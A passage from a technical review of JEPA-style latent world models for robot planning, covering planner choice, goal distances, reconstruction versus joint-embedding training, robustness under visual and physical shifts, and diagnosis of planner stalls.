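The new design did best in every row except placing objects in Robocasa, and its lead was largest on Wall. The Robocasa results are too noisy to rank the models, with standard deviations of up to 17 points. They are also low, even though Terver and colleagues made the tasks easier by starting the arm and the object close to the target. They did this because the benchmark's own pick-and-place tasks require plans too long for these planners.

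DINO-WM scored 66 per cent on Push-T here and 92 per cent in the tests by Maes and colleagues. The test here was harder because the goal was 30 steps away and the agent had exactly 30 steps, so it made one plan and could not correct it. In the tests by Maes and colleagues, the agent had twice as many steps as it needed and a chance to plan again. Training also differed, and success rates from different papers are not comparable without these details.

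A predictor trained on single frames did much worse than one trained on two, because a single frame does not show speed. Three frames worked best in simulation and five on Droid. Longer histories left fewer usable recordings. With 14 frames, 14 per cent of Droid's videos were too short.

Adding proprioception helped in every setting tested. Without it, the arm in Metaworld got close to the goal and then oscillated around it, because moving the last centimetre hardly changes the encoding of the image.

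Planning worked better with DINO encoders, which learn from still images, than with V-JEPA encoders, which learn from video. Terver and colleagues suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply, so that only a few parts of the latent state change when an object moves. They did not run an experiment to isolate this effect.

Larger networks improved results on Droid but not in simulation. One possible reason is that a larger encoder records more about the scene, so the few details that matter for the goal make up less of the total distance to the goal. In a Metaworld example, these distances varied about a tenth as much, in relative terms, with a large encoder as with a small one. That makes it harder for a planner to distinguish a good plan from a mediocre one.

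Terver and colleagues also varied how many steps the predictor was trained to roll out. Two steps worked best in simulation and six on Droid. Training on longer rollouts teaches the predictor to recover from its own errors, but probably makes it less accurate on a single step. The bound on compounding error given earlier, $\Delta(1+K+K^2+\dots)$, shows why the best rollout length can vary. Suppose longer training raises the one-step error $\Delta$ from 1 to 1.2. If it also lowers the stretching factor $K$ from 2 to 1.5, the bound after three steps falls from 7 to 5.7. If it lowers $K$ only from 1.2 to 1.1, the bound rises from 3.6 to 4.0. They conjecture that noisy real recordings resemble the first case and clean simulations the second.

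### Prediction accuracy and planning success

If success mainly reflected the model's quality, better predictions would reliably lead to better planning. Terver and colleagues checked this by recording prediction error and success rate at many points during training and computing the rank correlation between them. A correlation of 1 would mean that success always rose when error fell.

| Task | Average correlation between lower one-step error and success |
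|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.86 |
| Wall | 0.81 |
| Maze | 0.57 |
| Metaworld | 0.47 |

In the maze, the correlation between prediction accuracy and success ranged from 0.36 to 0.86 across models. Both tend to improve during training, which produces some correlation by itself, so even the high values do not prove that accuracy causes success. Prediction error is still a useful guide during training on some tasks, though a poor one on others.

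Two models with equal errors can also plan differently. In one experiment on Wall, Terver and colleagues compared two ways of feeding the action into the predictor. Both models had the same error on new recordings, but one occasionally led the planner to choose extremely large actions, and it succeeded less often. Recordings contain few such actions, so errors on them barely affect the average.

Similarly, the faulty public version of V-JEPA 2-AC planned much worse than the corrected version, yet pictures decoded from its predictions looked about as good. It also seemed to pass a simple test of cause and effect, in which a cup should rise with the robot's gripper if the gripper closes on it first, but not if the gripper opens. Passing this test takes some knowledge of what gripping does, but evidently less than a planner needs.

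Some planning failures come from wrong predictions. On a Metaworld task of moving an object from one bin to another, the planner found actions that the model predicted would pick up the object and carry it to the target. In the simulator, the arm reached the target without the object. This is consistent with model exploitation, in which the planner's search finds actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. But the model may instead predict success too readily for any grasp, in which case the planner would encounter the error without searching for it.

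A high success rate therefore shows that the model was accurate enough, for the actions the planner evaluated, to rank a good plan near the top. The model may still be inaccurate for other actions. A low success rate is harder to interpret, because a planner can fail even with a perfect model.

### When the distance to the goal misleads

The latent distance to the goal picture can mislead a planner even if the latent state records the robot's position exactly and every prediction is correct. Suppose the robot stands half a metre from a wall and the goal is directly opposite, half a metre beyond the wall. The only door is three metres along the wall.

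| Where the plan ends | Straight-line distance to the goal | Remaining route through the door |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0 m | 6.1 m |
| Against the wall | 0.5 m | 6.0 m |
| Two metres towards the door | 2.1 m | 4.1 m |
| In the doorway | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |

A planner that looks three metres ahead sends the robot into the wall. It has to look about six metres ahead for the route through the door to score better. Theorem 4 of Klindt and colleagues does not solve this problem, because it guarantees only the same plan that the straight-line distance between true positions would give.

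The choice of search method matters for the same reason. Gradient descent improves a plan only through small changes. If a plan ends at the wall, small changes towards the door increase the distance to the goal, so the plan keeps ending at the wall. CEM's random samples may include a plan that goes through the door. Terver and colleagues measured the difference with DINO-WM. NeverGrad, in the table below, is a library of search methods that also work by sampling. In their tests, it explored more widely than CEM and settled on a plan more slowly.

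| Planner | Maze | Wall | Push-T | Metaworld, reach | Metaworld, reach round a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 81.6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| NeverGrad | 54.2 | 25.3 | 47.6 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| Gradient descent | 14.5 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 62.2 | 50.0 |

The same model design succeeded in 64 per cent of trials on Wall with CEM and almost never with gradient descent. In failed trials, the agent either drove into the wall or drifted to the edge of the image. In Metaworld, where moving roughly straight towards the goal usually works, gradient descent beat CEM.

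Tasks that involve touching objects are also harder to plan. If a plan stops a centimetre short of a block, the block doesn't move, and small changes to the plan that still miss the block make no difference. The part of the distance that depends on the block is then flat, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Sampling can also fail, because useful plans may be rare. If one random action sequence in 10,000 pushes the block usefully, a first round of 300 samples has only a 3 per cent chance of containing one.

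Gradient-based search can sometimes work on Push-T. Using Adam, a variant of gradient descent, Maes and colleagues got 84 per cent success with LeWorldModel and 80 per cent with PLDM, while Terver and colleagues got 8 per cent with DINO-WM. Their tests differed in other ways, but LeWorldModel and PLDM also have smaller latent states trained for the task, which may make the distance to the goal change more smoothly and so help the search. With plain gradient descent, LeWorldModel's success fell to 26 per cent. The choice of planner also affects comparisons between models. LeWorldModel leads PLDM by 18 points with CEM but by only 4 with Adam.

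### Better distances and subgoals

A more useful distance would count the steps still needed to reach the goal, which reinforcement learning can estimate. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a state $d$ steps away has a value of $0.99^d$. For a robot that moves 10 cm per step, the value is 0.55 at the position against the wall and 0.66 at the position two metres towards the door. A planner that maximised this value would head for the door even if it could look only two metres ahead.

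GCIVL and GCIQL, two of the methods that Maes and colleagues used for comparison, learn values of this kind from recordings and use them to train a policy that acts without a world model. A JEPA planner could instead use such a value to score the end of each plan, much as TD-MPC2 does for a fixed reward. But the value is a learned estimate, so it would add another source of errors for the planner to exploit.

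The latent space can also become easier to plan in without a separate value. Maes and colleagues measured how straight the recorded episodes were in latent space, using the cosine of the angle between one latent step and the next:

$$\frac{(z_{t+1}-z_t)\cdot(z_{t+2}-z_{t+1})}{\lVert z_{t+1}-z_t\rVert\,\lVert z_{t+2}-z_{t+1}\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the path continues in the same direction. Every step along a straight path to a goal reduces the distance to it. LeWorldModel's paths on Push-T became straighter during training and ended up straighter than PLDM's, although only PLDM has a loss term that encourages smooth paths. The straighter paths may contribute to LeWorldModel's better planning on that task, but the measurement doesn't establish this.

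Subgoals avoid the problem by keeping each search short. A robot that first aims for the doorway and then for the goal can use the straight-line distance for both. V-JEPA 2-AC used subgoals chosen by hand, while H-JEPA's higher levels produce them automatically, and this accounts for much of H-JEPA's success in the legged robot's maze. *FF-JEPA* (2026) keeps LeWorldModel's encoder, predictor and CEM planner and adds task-specific subgoals. It learns to choose them without action labels, so it could also learn from recordings that lack those labels. Subgoals help only if the planner can reach them, and a predicted subgoal may be a latent state that no real situation produces.

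### Letting a policy propose the plans

Another remedy is to begin the search with plausible plans. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder, a predictor and a policy together in one network of about 17 million parameters. The policy learns to turn random noise into action sequences like those in the recordings, given the goal picture and the number of steps remaining. Because it starts from noise, it can propose several ways to reach the same goal.

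The agent plans by building many candidate action sequences. For each candidate, the policy proposes a short sequence of actions, the predictor estimates where the first five lead, and the policy continues from that predicted state. Gradient descent then adjusts every candidate to bring its predicted end closer to the goal, with a small penalty for moving far from the original proposal. The agent carries out the first five actions of the best candidate and plans again.

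Fu and colleagues tested LeWAM on ten simulated tasks, mostly with goals 25 steps away and a limit of 50 steps. It averaged 93.5 per cent success, compared with 50.9 per cent for LeWorldModel with CEM, and had the higher success rate on every task. On tasks with a lot of contact between objects, LeWAM averaged 89.7 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent for an earlier JEPA. On one of these tasks, Transport, the success rates were 83.3 and 2.8 per cent. LeWAM was also 32 times faster, at 52.5 plans per second.

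They then moved the goals on four tasks to states that the recorded agent had reached in 100 steps, without retraining the models. LeWAM succeeded in 46.2 per cent of trials, a large improvement on LeWorldModel's 10.9 per cent, but it still failed more than half the time.

It is difficult to say how much of the gain comes from a better world model, because LeWAM also differs from LeWorldModel in its encoder, training loss and planner, and its policy has learned from recordings which actions lead to which goals. On the Puzzle task, a policy trained only to imitate the recordings reached 44.0 per cent, and LeWAM reached 80.7. Imitation therefore probably does not explain the whole gain, but the imitation policy used a frozen DINOv2 encoder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning.

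Like MuZero's policy prior, LeWAM's policy keeps the search close to the data but makes it likely to miss good plans that the policy would not propose. The model has an even smaller role in WARP-JEPA, where it only chooses among finished proposals. A model used this way needs to rank a few plausible plans correctly, which is much easier than predicting the result of any action a planner might try.

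*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a different system that is also called LeWAM. Its planner searches over the random noise that the policy turns into actions, rather than the actions themselves, so it considers only plans that the policy could have produced. The method improved average performance across tasks without further training, but planning is slow and still requires a goal.

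## Comparisons with models that reconstruct their inputs

LeCun's main argument for JEPAs is that predicting pixels wastes a model's capacity on details that nobody can predict and no task needs, such as the movement of leaves behind a car. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, add that modelling every pixel takes a lot of computation. This second objection applies mainly to models that generate images while planning, like the one that planned more slowly than V-JEPA 2-AC. DreamerV3 trains with a decoder, but its rollouts stay in latent space, so it doesn't need to generate images to train its policy. That leaves the question of whether training a model to reconstruct pixels makes its latent state worse.

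### What a pixel loss rewards

Suppose switching on the lamp in the two-room example brightens 5,000 pixels by 0.2 each, while opening the door changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each. The lamp is on half the time and the door is open half the time, independently of each other. The lamp then contributes $5{,}000\times0.2^2/4=50$ to the total pixel variance and the door contributes $100\times0.5^2/4=6.25$. A linear encoder with room for only one number gets a lower reconstruction error by recording the lamp than by recording the door. With room for two numbers, it can record both.

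This applies to reconstructing the current frame, as DreamerV3 does. If a network predicts the next frame instead, the lamp's current state doesn't help, because the next flicker is random. The lamp adds the same error whatever the encoder records, so training a simple predictor doesn't favor encoding it. A generative model that has to produce realistic frames must still learn how often the lamp is lit and what the room looks like with it on and off.

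Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured the mismatch between reconstruction and classification on photographs. They trained one classifier on the directions in which pixels vary most and another on those in which they vary least. On TinyImageNet, the first reached 45 per cent accuracy using directions that explain 90 per cent of the pixel variance, and the second reached 55 per cent using directions that explain only 20 per cent. Autoencoders also learn the high-variance directions first, so they must train for a long time before they learn the features that classification needs.

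However, a model trained on pixels can still learn those features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders that reconstructed images equally well, but one of each pair also learned to classify them. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy on a ten-class dataset ranged from 50 to almost 90 per cent. An encoder with enough capacity can keep the features for both tasks, and hiding parts of the image during training often helps. The mismatch was also small for images without backgrounds. All these tests are about recognising what is in a photograph, but a robot also needs to know where things are.

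### When each method keeps the right feature

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out when each approach succeeds, using linear models and altered copies of each training example. A reconstruction method recovers the original from an altered copy. A joint-embedding method gives two altered copies of the same example similar codes. Let $v$ be a feature's variance in the data and $d$ the variance that the alterations add to it. If the features vary independently, their solutions amount to ranking features by these scores and keeping the highest:

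$$\text{reconstruction: } v\cdot\frac{v}{v+d}\qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+d}$$

The fraction is the correlation between the feature's values in two altered copies. Reconstruction multiplies this fraction by the feature's size, while joint embedding ignores size.

| Feature | $v$ | $d$ | Reconstruction score | Joint-embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
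| Bright lamp that differs between copies | 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Faint wallpaper that hardly differs between copies | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

If each model can encode only one feature, the reconstruction model keeps the lamp and the joint-embedding model keeps the wallpaper, so neither keeps the door. Each would keep the door if the feature it kept instead were removed from the scene.

Reconstruction therefore suits data in which the irrelevant variation is weak, and joint embedding suits data in which it is strong, provided the training pairs differ in the things the encoder should ignore. If the alterations otherwise affect all features equally, joint embedding becomes the better choice once the irrelevant variance exceeds the relevant variance. Van Assel and colleagues prove that more data cannot make up for badly chosen pairs in either method, although it can in supervised learning.

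They also tested deep networks on corrupted photographs. As the corruption went from mild to severe, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1 per cent for MAE, a reconstruction method, compared with 10.5 per cent for DINO and 12.4 per cent for BYOL, both joint-embedding methods. The networks were trained on still images and had no actions to predict.

A video JEPA trains on pairs of successive frames. By analogy, its encoder should discard whatever changes unpredictably from frame to frame and keep whatever stays the same, including a static background that no task needs.

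### Slow and static distractors

Sobal and colleagues, including LeCun, found this failure in a very simple test in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022). Each video showed a dot moving around a square in response to known actions, over a noisy background. The background either changed at every frame or stayed fixed within each video and differed between videos. The researchers trained JEPAs and a reconstruction model with the same encoder and predictor designs on a million such videos, then used a linear probe to read the dot's position from the predicted latent states.

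All the methods worked when the background kept changing, although the reconstruction model needed retuning as the noise grew brighter. With a fixed background, the JEPAs failed to track the dot, while the reconstruction model tracked it as long as the noise was at most 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

More training data may not fix this, because an encoder can get a perfect score without recording the dot at all. Suppose it copies some of the background noise into the latent state. The noise doesn't change during a video, so a predictor that outputs its own input has zero error. The penalties against collapse are zero too, the variance penalty because the noise differs between videos and the covariance penalty because its components are independent.

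Terver, Balestriero and colleagues found a similar problem in a two-room task where the wall's position is random. Their JEPA planner succeeded in 97 per cent of trials when trained with a loss for decoding actions (inverse dynamics) and in 1 per cent without it. They attribute the drop to the same kind of shortcut. In the tests by Sobal and colleagues, inverse dynamics alone also found the dot against every background, but it did not capture additional dots that the agent didn't control.

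*MotionJEPA* (2026) tested a version of the video game Pong in sequences of four frames. According to Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, the JEPA world model there encoded the score, which rarely changes, and suppressed the ball. Levy and colleagues argue that a feature's own speed or predictability is only part of the explanation. They prove that a perfectly trained JEPA chooses the set of features $S$ whose present values $Y_t(S)$ carry the most information about the same set's next values:

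$$\max_S\ I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, and the comparison covers only sets that fit in the latent state. A randomly changing traffic light would normally be left out, but it can be included if its colour predicts whether a cyclist will ride or stop. In their test, a random light appeared beside two images and influenced which of them would be replaced next. The stronger its influence, the more accurately a probe could read the light from the latent state, even though the light's next colour was still a 50/50 chance. The latent state in these tests had only three numbers, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown.

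The same theory explains a failure that matters more for control. In an experiment by Pendharkar, which Levy and colleagues review, a random visual cue determined which action would earn a reward but did not help predict anything else in the images. Training did not include the reward, and probes could barely detect the cue in the latent state. If training included a reward loss, as in TD-MPC2, recording the cue would help reduce that loss.

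Levy and colleagues also suggest that giving the predictor the agent's actions should favour features that the agent affects. A test of LeWorldModel in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) found the opposite. One ball bounced by itself, and the agent had to move a second ball to a target without hitting the first. Distances in latent space correlated at 0.40 with differences in the free ball's position and at almost exactly zero with differences in the controlled ball's. A probe might still recover the controlled ball's position, but LeWorldModel's planner scores plans by these distances.

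### Removing the decoder from Dreamer

Reconstruction has a clear advantage over training on rewards alone because it provides many targets at every step, even when rewards are rare. For a colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels, the model has 12,288 numbers to match. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the DreamerV3 paper, tested this by preventing either the reward and value losses or the reconstruction loss from shaping the latent state. The agent depended mostly on reconstruction. A JEPA's loss also provides many targets per step, so this result supports using rich training signals but does not show that they have to be pixels.

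A more direct test is to replace the decoder and leave the rest of the system alone. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, did this with DreamerV3. Their system compares a linear projection of the latent state with the encoder's output for the same frame. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across a batch, between component $i$ of one and component $j$ of the other, the new loss is

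$$\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

The left-hand sum makes matching components agree, and the right-hand sum discourages different components from carrying the same information. The reward losses and the policy training stay the same.

R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 simulated control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, and it trained 1.59 times faster. It did substantially better on a new set of tasks in which the important objects are tiny, such as a target shrunk to a third of its usual size. The benefit should be largest on these tasks if the argument about wasted capacity is right. But Morihira and colleagues designed the tasks to expose this weakness, and they ran DreamerV3 from its official code and R2-Dreamer from their own, so differences in implementation may account for part of the gap.

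R2-Dreamer also matches the latent state to the current frame, while a JEPA predicts a later one. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) is closer to a JEPA because it trains by predicting representations. It matched the reconstruction-based Dreamer on Crafter, a simple survival game. These results show that Dreamer doesn't need a decoder on the tasks tested. They give little reason to expect it to perform better without one, except when the objects that matter are very small.

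Rewards also shape the latent state in R2-Dreamer, which may hide differences between the other losses. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) avoids this in one setting, where task rewards do not update the world model. It tests three losses on the same Dreamer backbone, including one that trains the model to predict the next frame's encoding.

There is less evidence about planning towards goal images. Maes and colleagues did not compare LeWorldModel with any world model trained by reconstruction, so their results cannot show that it succeeded because it predicts latents. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same recordings, with encoders of the same size, and give them the same planner. It would also include both flickering and static distractors, since each kind of distractor favours a different method.

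Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come nearer to such a test in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*. They report that latent prediction was more robust than input-level prediction when observations were unpredictable or planning was difficult. In their theory, a smaller latent state takes less data to learn but discards some information about what follows an action. Predicting the raw input discards nothing and needs the most data. However, their guarantee for plans of several steps assumes that each action has exactly one possible result, so it does not cover the unpredictable detail central to LeCun's argument.

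### Dreamer 4 and interactive video models

The strongest evidence for generative training comes from larger systems. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft requires a long series of steps, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it using only recorded play. Dreamer 4 also substantially outperformed VPT, OpenAI's earlier agent, with a hundredth of the data. Its model has 2 billion parameters, with 400 million in the network that compresses the frames and 1.6 billion in the network that predicts what happens next.

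Dreamer 4 also outperformed policies trained only to imitate the recordings, so practising inside a generative model can improve control. These comparisons do not show whether a JEPA of similar size could do as well. Dreamer 4 also has features of both approaches, because it makes its predictions in a compressed space and can decode them into images.

Interactive video models generate new frames in response to a user's actions. Genie, for example, learned to produce playable two-dimensional worlds from internet videos without action labels. After surveying 200 works, Wang and colleagues conclude that generative models can already replace conventional simulators for interaction and control in some settings. They also list recurring faults: objects appear or vanish without cause, scenes change shape over long rollouts, and the same action has different effects at different times. A realistic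 frame therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep track of the objects in it. Only 6 of the 163 systems they examined let a program query the state of an object or a physical quantity while the model is running.

### The dispute in 2026

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. The money will pay for larger tests, but it is not evidence that latent prediction is better. Developers of generative models have a different goal, which is to build simulators whose output people can inspect and in which other agents can train. A JEPA without a decoder produces no images for either purpose. Wang and colleagues think the approaches are converging, with newer systems borrowing from both.

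A third group expects systems built on language models to acquire a good enough world model without a separate architecture. LeCun calls language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. In his 2022 paper, he doubted that making them larger would be enough, because they work on discrete tokens, which suit text better than video, and because they had only limited ways to reason towards a goal.

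The objection about reasoning has become much harder to defend. By 2026, systems built on language models were solving research-level mathematics problems and completing programming tasks that take skilled people hours. Such work involves planning many steps ahead and predicting outcomes, such as what a change to a program will do. But proofs and programs consist of discrete symbols, so success with them is weak evidence about learning physical dynamics from video.

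In a small direct comparison in the Dreamer 4 experiments, policies that imitated human Minecraft players did better with Dreamer 4's learned representations than with Gemma 3, an open Google model that handles text and images. Gemma 3 is far weaker than the best systems of 2026, and Dreamer 4's model had trained on Minecraft. The result supports training on video from the environment where an agent will act, but it doesn't establish a limit on what language models can learn.

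## Tests under changed conditions

Most of the planning trials described so far tested a model in the same environment it was trained in. A planner can do well there by relying on regularities that hold only in that environment, such as a white background. Changing one thing at a time after training shows which of these regularities the planner needs. Maes and colleagues built stable-worldmodel partly for such tests. In its simulators, a researcher can change how objects look, their geometry (size, shape, position) or their physics (mass, friction, gravity), and the change stays fixed for the whole episode. For closed programs such as Atari games, the platform can only alter the picture, for instance by blurring it or covering part of it.

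### Push-T under increasing shift

Maes and colleagues trained models on expert recordings of Push-T, the block-pushing task, and tested them on starts and goals from four sources: the training episodes, expert episodes held out of training, episodes played by a random policy, and random-policy episodes with every available factor changed. The goal distance and step limit matched those in LeWorldModel's original trials.

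Success rates fell sharply when the agent's start and goal situations came from random-policy episodes instead of expert ones, with nothing else changed. LeWorldModel's rate fell from 94 to 50.8 per cent, PLDM's from 78 to 50.8 per cent, and DINO-WM's from 92 to 20 per cent. The next table gives success in per cent on random-policy episodes with one factor, such as colour, changed. The anchor is a fixed green T that serves as a visual landmark.

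| Changed factor | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Agent size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Agent shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Anchor position | 32 | 18 | 4 |
| Agent velocity | 16 | 16 | 14 |

Changing the background colour reduced success most for LeWorldModel and PLDM, although it does not affect how the block moves. LeWorldModel still performed reasonably well on pale backgrounds and on green ones, perhaps because the anchor is green, but its success rate fell sharply on strong red, blue and purple. DINO-WM's scores under new colours look stable only because they were already low. The percentages are consistent with 50 trials per factor, which would give a standard error of about 6 points at 20 per cent success, so small differences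 between rows could be due to chance.

Even when trained on the fixed recordings of expert episodes, TD-MPC2 succeeded in only 12 per cent of trials. Maes and colleagues suspect that its planner chose actions unlike the experts', which caused errors in the predictor's output. The same code did about as well as SAC or better on standard control tasks where it collected its own data.

### Why prediction error is a poor guide to success

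Prediction error rose with each level of shift. But in 256 trials per level, Maes and colleagues found that the errors of successful and failed trials at the same level largely overlapped for both LeWorldModel and PLDM. Terver and colleagues had found a strong correlation between error and success on Push-T, but they compared stages of training, during which both usually improve, while Maes and colleagues compared trials with the same trained model.

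A planner only has to rank its candidate plans correctly. Suppose the latent state consists of a robot's position and a lamp's brightness, and the goal is position 10 with the lamp off. There are three candidate plans, and the lamp is off at the end of each. One model wrongly predicts a brightness of 3 for every plan. Another predicts the brightness correctly but misplaces the robot by 0.6 in two of the plans.

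| Plan | True final position | True squared distance to goal | With the lamp error | With the position errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 2.56 (predicts 8.4) |
| B | 8 | 4 | 13 | 1.96 (predicts 8.6) |
| C | 6 | 16 | 25 | 16 (predicts 6) |
| Mean squared prediction error | | | 9 | 0.24 |

The model with the lamp error still picks plan A. The other model picks plan B, which ends twice as far from the goal, even though its mean squared error is almost 40 times smaller. In general, if a model adds the same error $e$ to the predicted ends $x_i$ and $x_j$ of two plans, the difference between their squared distances changes by

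$$2\,e\cdot(x_i-x_j)$$

This is zero when the error is at right angles to the difference between the plans, as the lamp error is here. A large shared error in the robot's position could change the ranking.

Prediction error is also a poor measure of whether the latent space separates the effects of different actions. *ATM* (2026) measured how well the action could be inferred from the change between two real latent states. Across three tasks, this measure tracked planning success much better than prediction loss did.

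### Predictive consistency

An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, measure how much a visual disturbance matters by the time a planner uses the prediction. They encode a short history of frames and a disturbed copy of it, roll both forward with the same actions, and compare the predicted states $\hat z_k$ and $\hat z'_k$:

$$\mathrm{ACPC}=\Big(\frac1H\sum_{k=1}^{H}\lVert\hat z_k-\hat z'_k\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

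By the triangle inequality, the disturbance can change the prediction error over these steps by at most this amount. The method also limits changes in the ranking of plans. If a disturbance moves a plan's predicted end by $r$, changing its distance from the goal from $d$ to $d'$, the squared distance changes by at most $r(d+d')$.

In the three-plan example, plan A truly leads plan B by 3. If a disturbance moves each end by at most 0.3, the two squared distances change by at most $0.3\times2.3=0.69$ and $0.3\times4.3=1.29$. These changes add up to at most 1.98, which is less than 3, so A stays ahead. With shifts of up to 0.6, the changes can add up to 4.32, so A is no longer guaranteed to stay ahead.

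Adding moderate random noise to the camera frames, but not to the goal picture, reduced LeWorldModel's success by 26 percentage points on Two-Room, 75 on Push-T, 41 on Reacher and 22 on Cube. An and colleagues then tried to predict how much noise would change the model's error on each recording. They started with a regression that used the noise level, the shift in the encoding and the one-step ACPC. Adding the eight-step ACPC cut the regression's error by 56 per cent. Rollouts with the wrong actions improved the prediction far less, so the effect of a disturbance depends on what the robot does next.

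A low ACPC means only that the disturbance hardly changes the predictions, not that they are right. A collapsed encoder would get a perfect score. An and colleagues therefore also check how often rollouts from different states stay further apart than rollouts from disturbed copies of one state. When they removed SIGReg from LeWorldModel, the model collapsed and this share fell from at least 97 per cent to 7 per cent.

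### Dark, blurred and late pictures

Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, tested how ten camera faults affected DINO-WM on a simulated drawer task. They measured how far each fault moved the latent state and how much of that difference remained after five predictions. They also took the plan that ranked first with a clean camera and checked where it ranked among the same 300 candidates under each fault. Finally, they ran the planner on 50 tasks.

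| Camera condition | Difference remaining | Median rank of the original best plan | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | | | 60% |
| Low light | 5% | 1 | 52% |
| Overexposure | 8% | 1 | 50% |
| Pictures 5 steps late | 33% | 32 | 66% |
| Pictures 10 steps late | 71% | 89.5 | 66% |

Delay disrupted the ranking of plans far more than bad lighting did, yet the success rate was no lower. Different plans can reach the same goal, and replanning can correct a poor start. However, the confidence interval for every change in success rate includes zero, so 50 tasks are too few to show that any of these faults helped or harmed the planner.

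Replacing an older frame in the history with a stale one changed the latent state by almost the same amount as replacing the newest frame. After five predictions, 4 per cent of the change remained when the older frame had been replaced, and 57 per cent when the newest had. Testing only the encoder would have made the two faults look about equally serious.

The most harmful fault also depends on the model. In low light, DINO-WM still succeeded in 8 of the 17 Cube tasks it had solved with a clean camera, while LeWorldModel succeeded in only 2 of its 15.

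### Planners that stall

A planner may fail under new conditions for reasons unrelated to those conditions. Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) studied JEPA planners that push blocks of several shapes in *Stuck in Place*. They called a failure a stall if the block hardly moved between the 20th and 30th rounds of planning. At least 97 per cent of failures were stalls on two unseen shapes, and also on the familiar T-shaped block and on Push-T in its original colours.

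These planners use gradient descent and start each search from the unused part of the previous plan. When the agent stalls, the model wrongly predicts that a small movement out and back will bring the block closer to the goal. The agent ends up where it began, so the planner starts again from nearly the same state and plan and finds the same movement. With CEM, which draws new random plans, the agent kept moving, but the block still stayed in place in at least 90 per cent of failures on three test sets. The planner therefore causes the agent to repeat a movement that the model wrongly predicts will help.

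### Separating the encoder, the predictor and the planner

A change in colour can make the encoder represent the scene incorrectly, and a change in friction can make the predictor wrong even when the encoder is right. The planner can also fail to find a good plan, or reject one because the distance it minimizes rates it as bad. Lee and colleagues used a simulator to distinguish these failures.

| Possible cause | Test | Example |
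|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Train a linear probe to read the true variable | With a red block, $R^2$ for its angle fell from 0.95 to 0.49, while its position stayed readable |
| Predictor | Compare the model's scores for plans with scores computed from the simulator's real frames | In 58% of the T-block stalls where some simple plan would have succeeded, the real frames favoured such a plan over staying put; the model never did |
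| Search | Look for a better plan that the model also prefers but the planner missed | None in 101 stalls, among the plans they tried |
| Distance to the goal | Check whether any plan scores better than staying put, even on real frames | None did in at least 93% of the cases where an agent stopped in a medium-sized maze |

The encoder test has to come first, because the simulator's frames pass through the same encoder. If the encoder misreads the block's angle, the predictions can match the encoded frames even though both are wrong. In the maze, the model predicted the result of staying put almost exactly, so better predictions would not have freed the agent.

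Another test replaces the learned predictor with the simulator and changes nothing else. *IMWM* (2026) reports that this barely improved planning and made it worse on one task. It attributes the remaining failures to search, but the test also leaves the distance to the goal unchanged, so it cannot by itself show whether search or that distance is responsible. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that planning on 16 robot tasks failed when the target lay beyond the end of the rollout, even with the simulator as predictor.

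*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a similar failure of LeWorldModel on Two-Room. The model reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions did best on the distant goals. The paper attributes the failure to the quantity that the planner minimizes.

### Adapting during use

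*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) lets the model keep learning while it plans. After each short series of actions, the program compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the new frame and takes one gradient step on the five most recent transitions. By default, it adjusts only the last layers of the encoder and predictor. Every episode starts from the original weights.

Lee and colleagues later compared AdaJEPA with two remedies that keep the weights fixed during use. One stores the model's recent errors and uses them to correct predictions for similar states and actions. The other starts every search from a random plan. Before use, both fine-tune the model on recordings of the planner's own behaviour. The table gives success rates in per cent with gradient descent.

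| Test | Original planner | Error memory | Random restarts | AdaJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T block (familiar) | 53.3 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 84.7 |
| I block (new) | 26.0 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Square block (new) | 23.3 | 36.0 | 42.7 | 36.7 |
| Original colours | 64.0 | 80.7 | 69.3 | 84.0 |
| Red agent | 44.0 | 62.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Red block | 11.3 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 8.7 |

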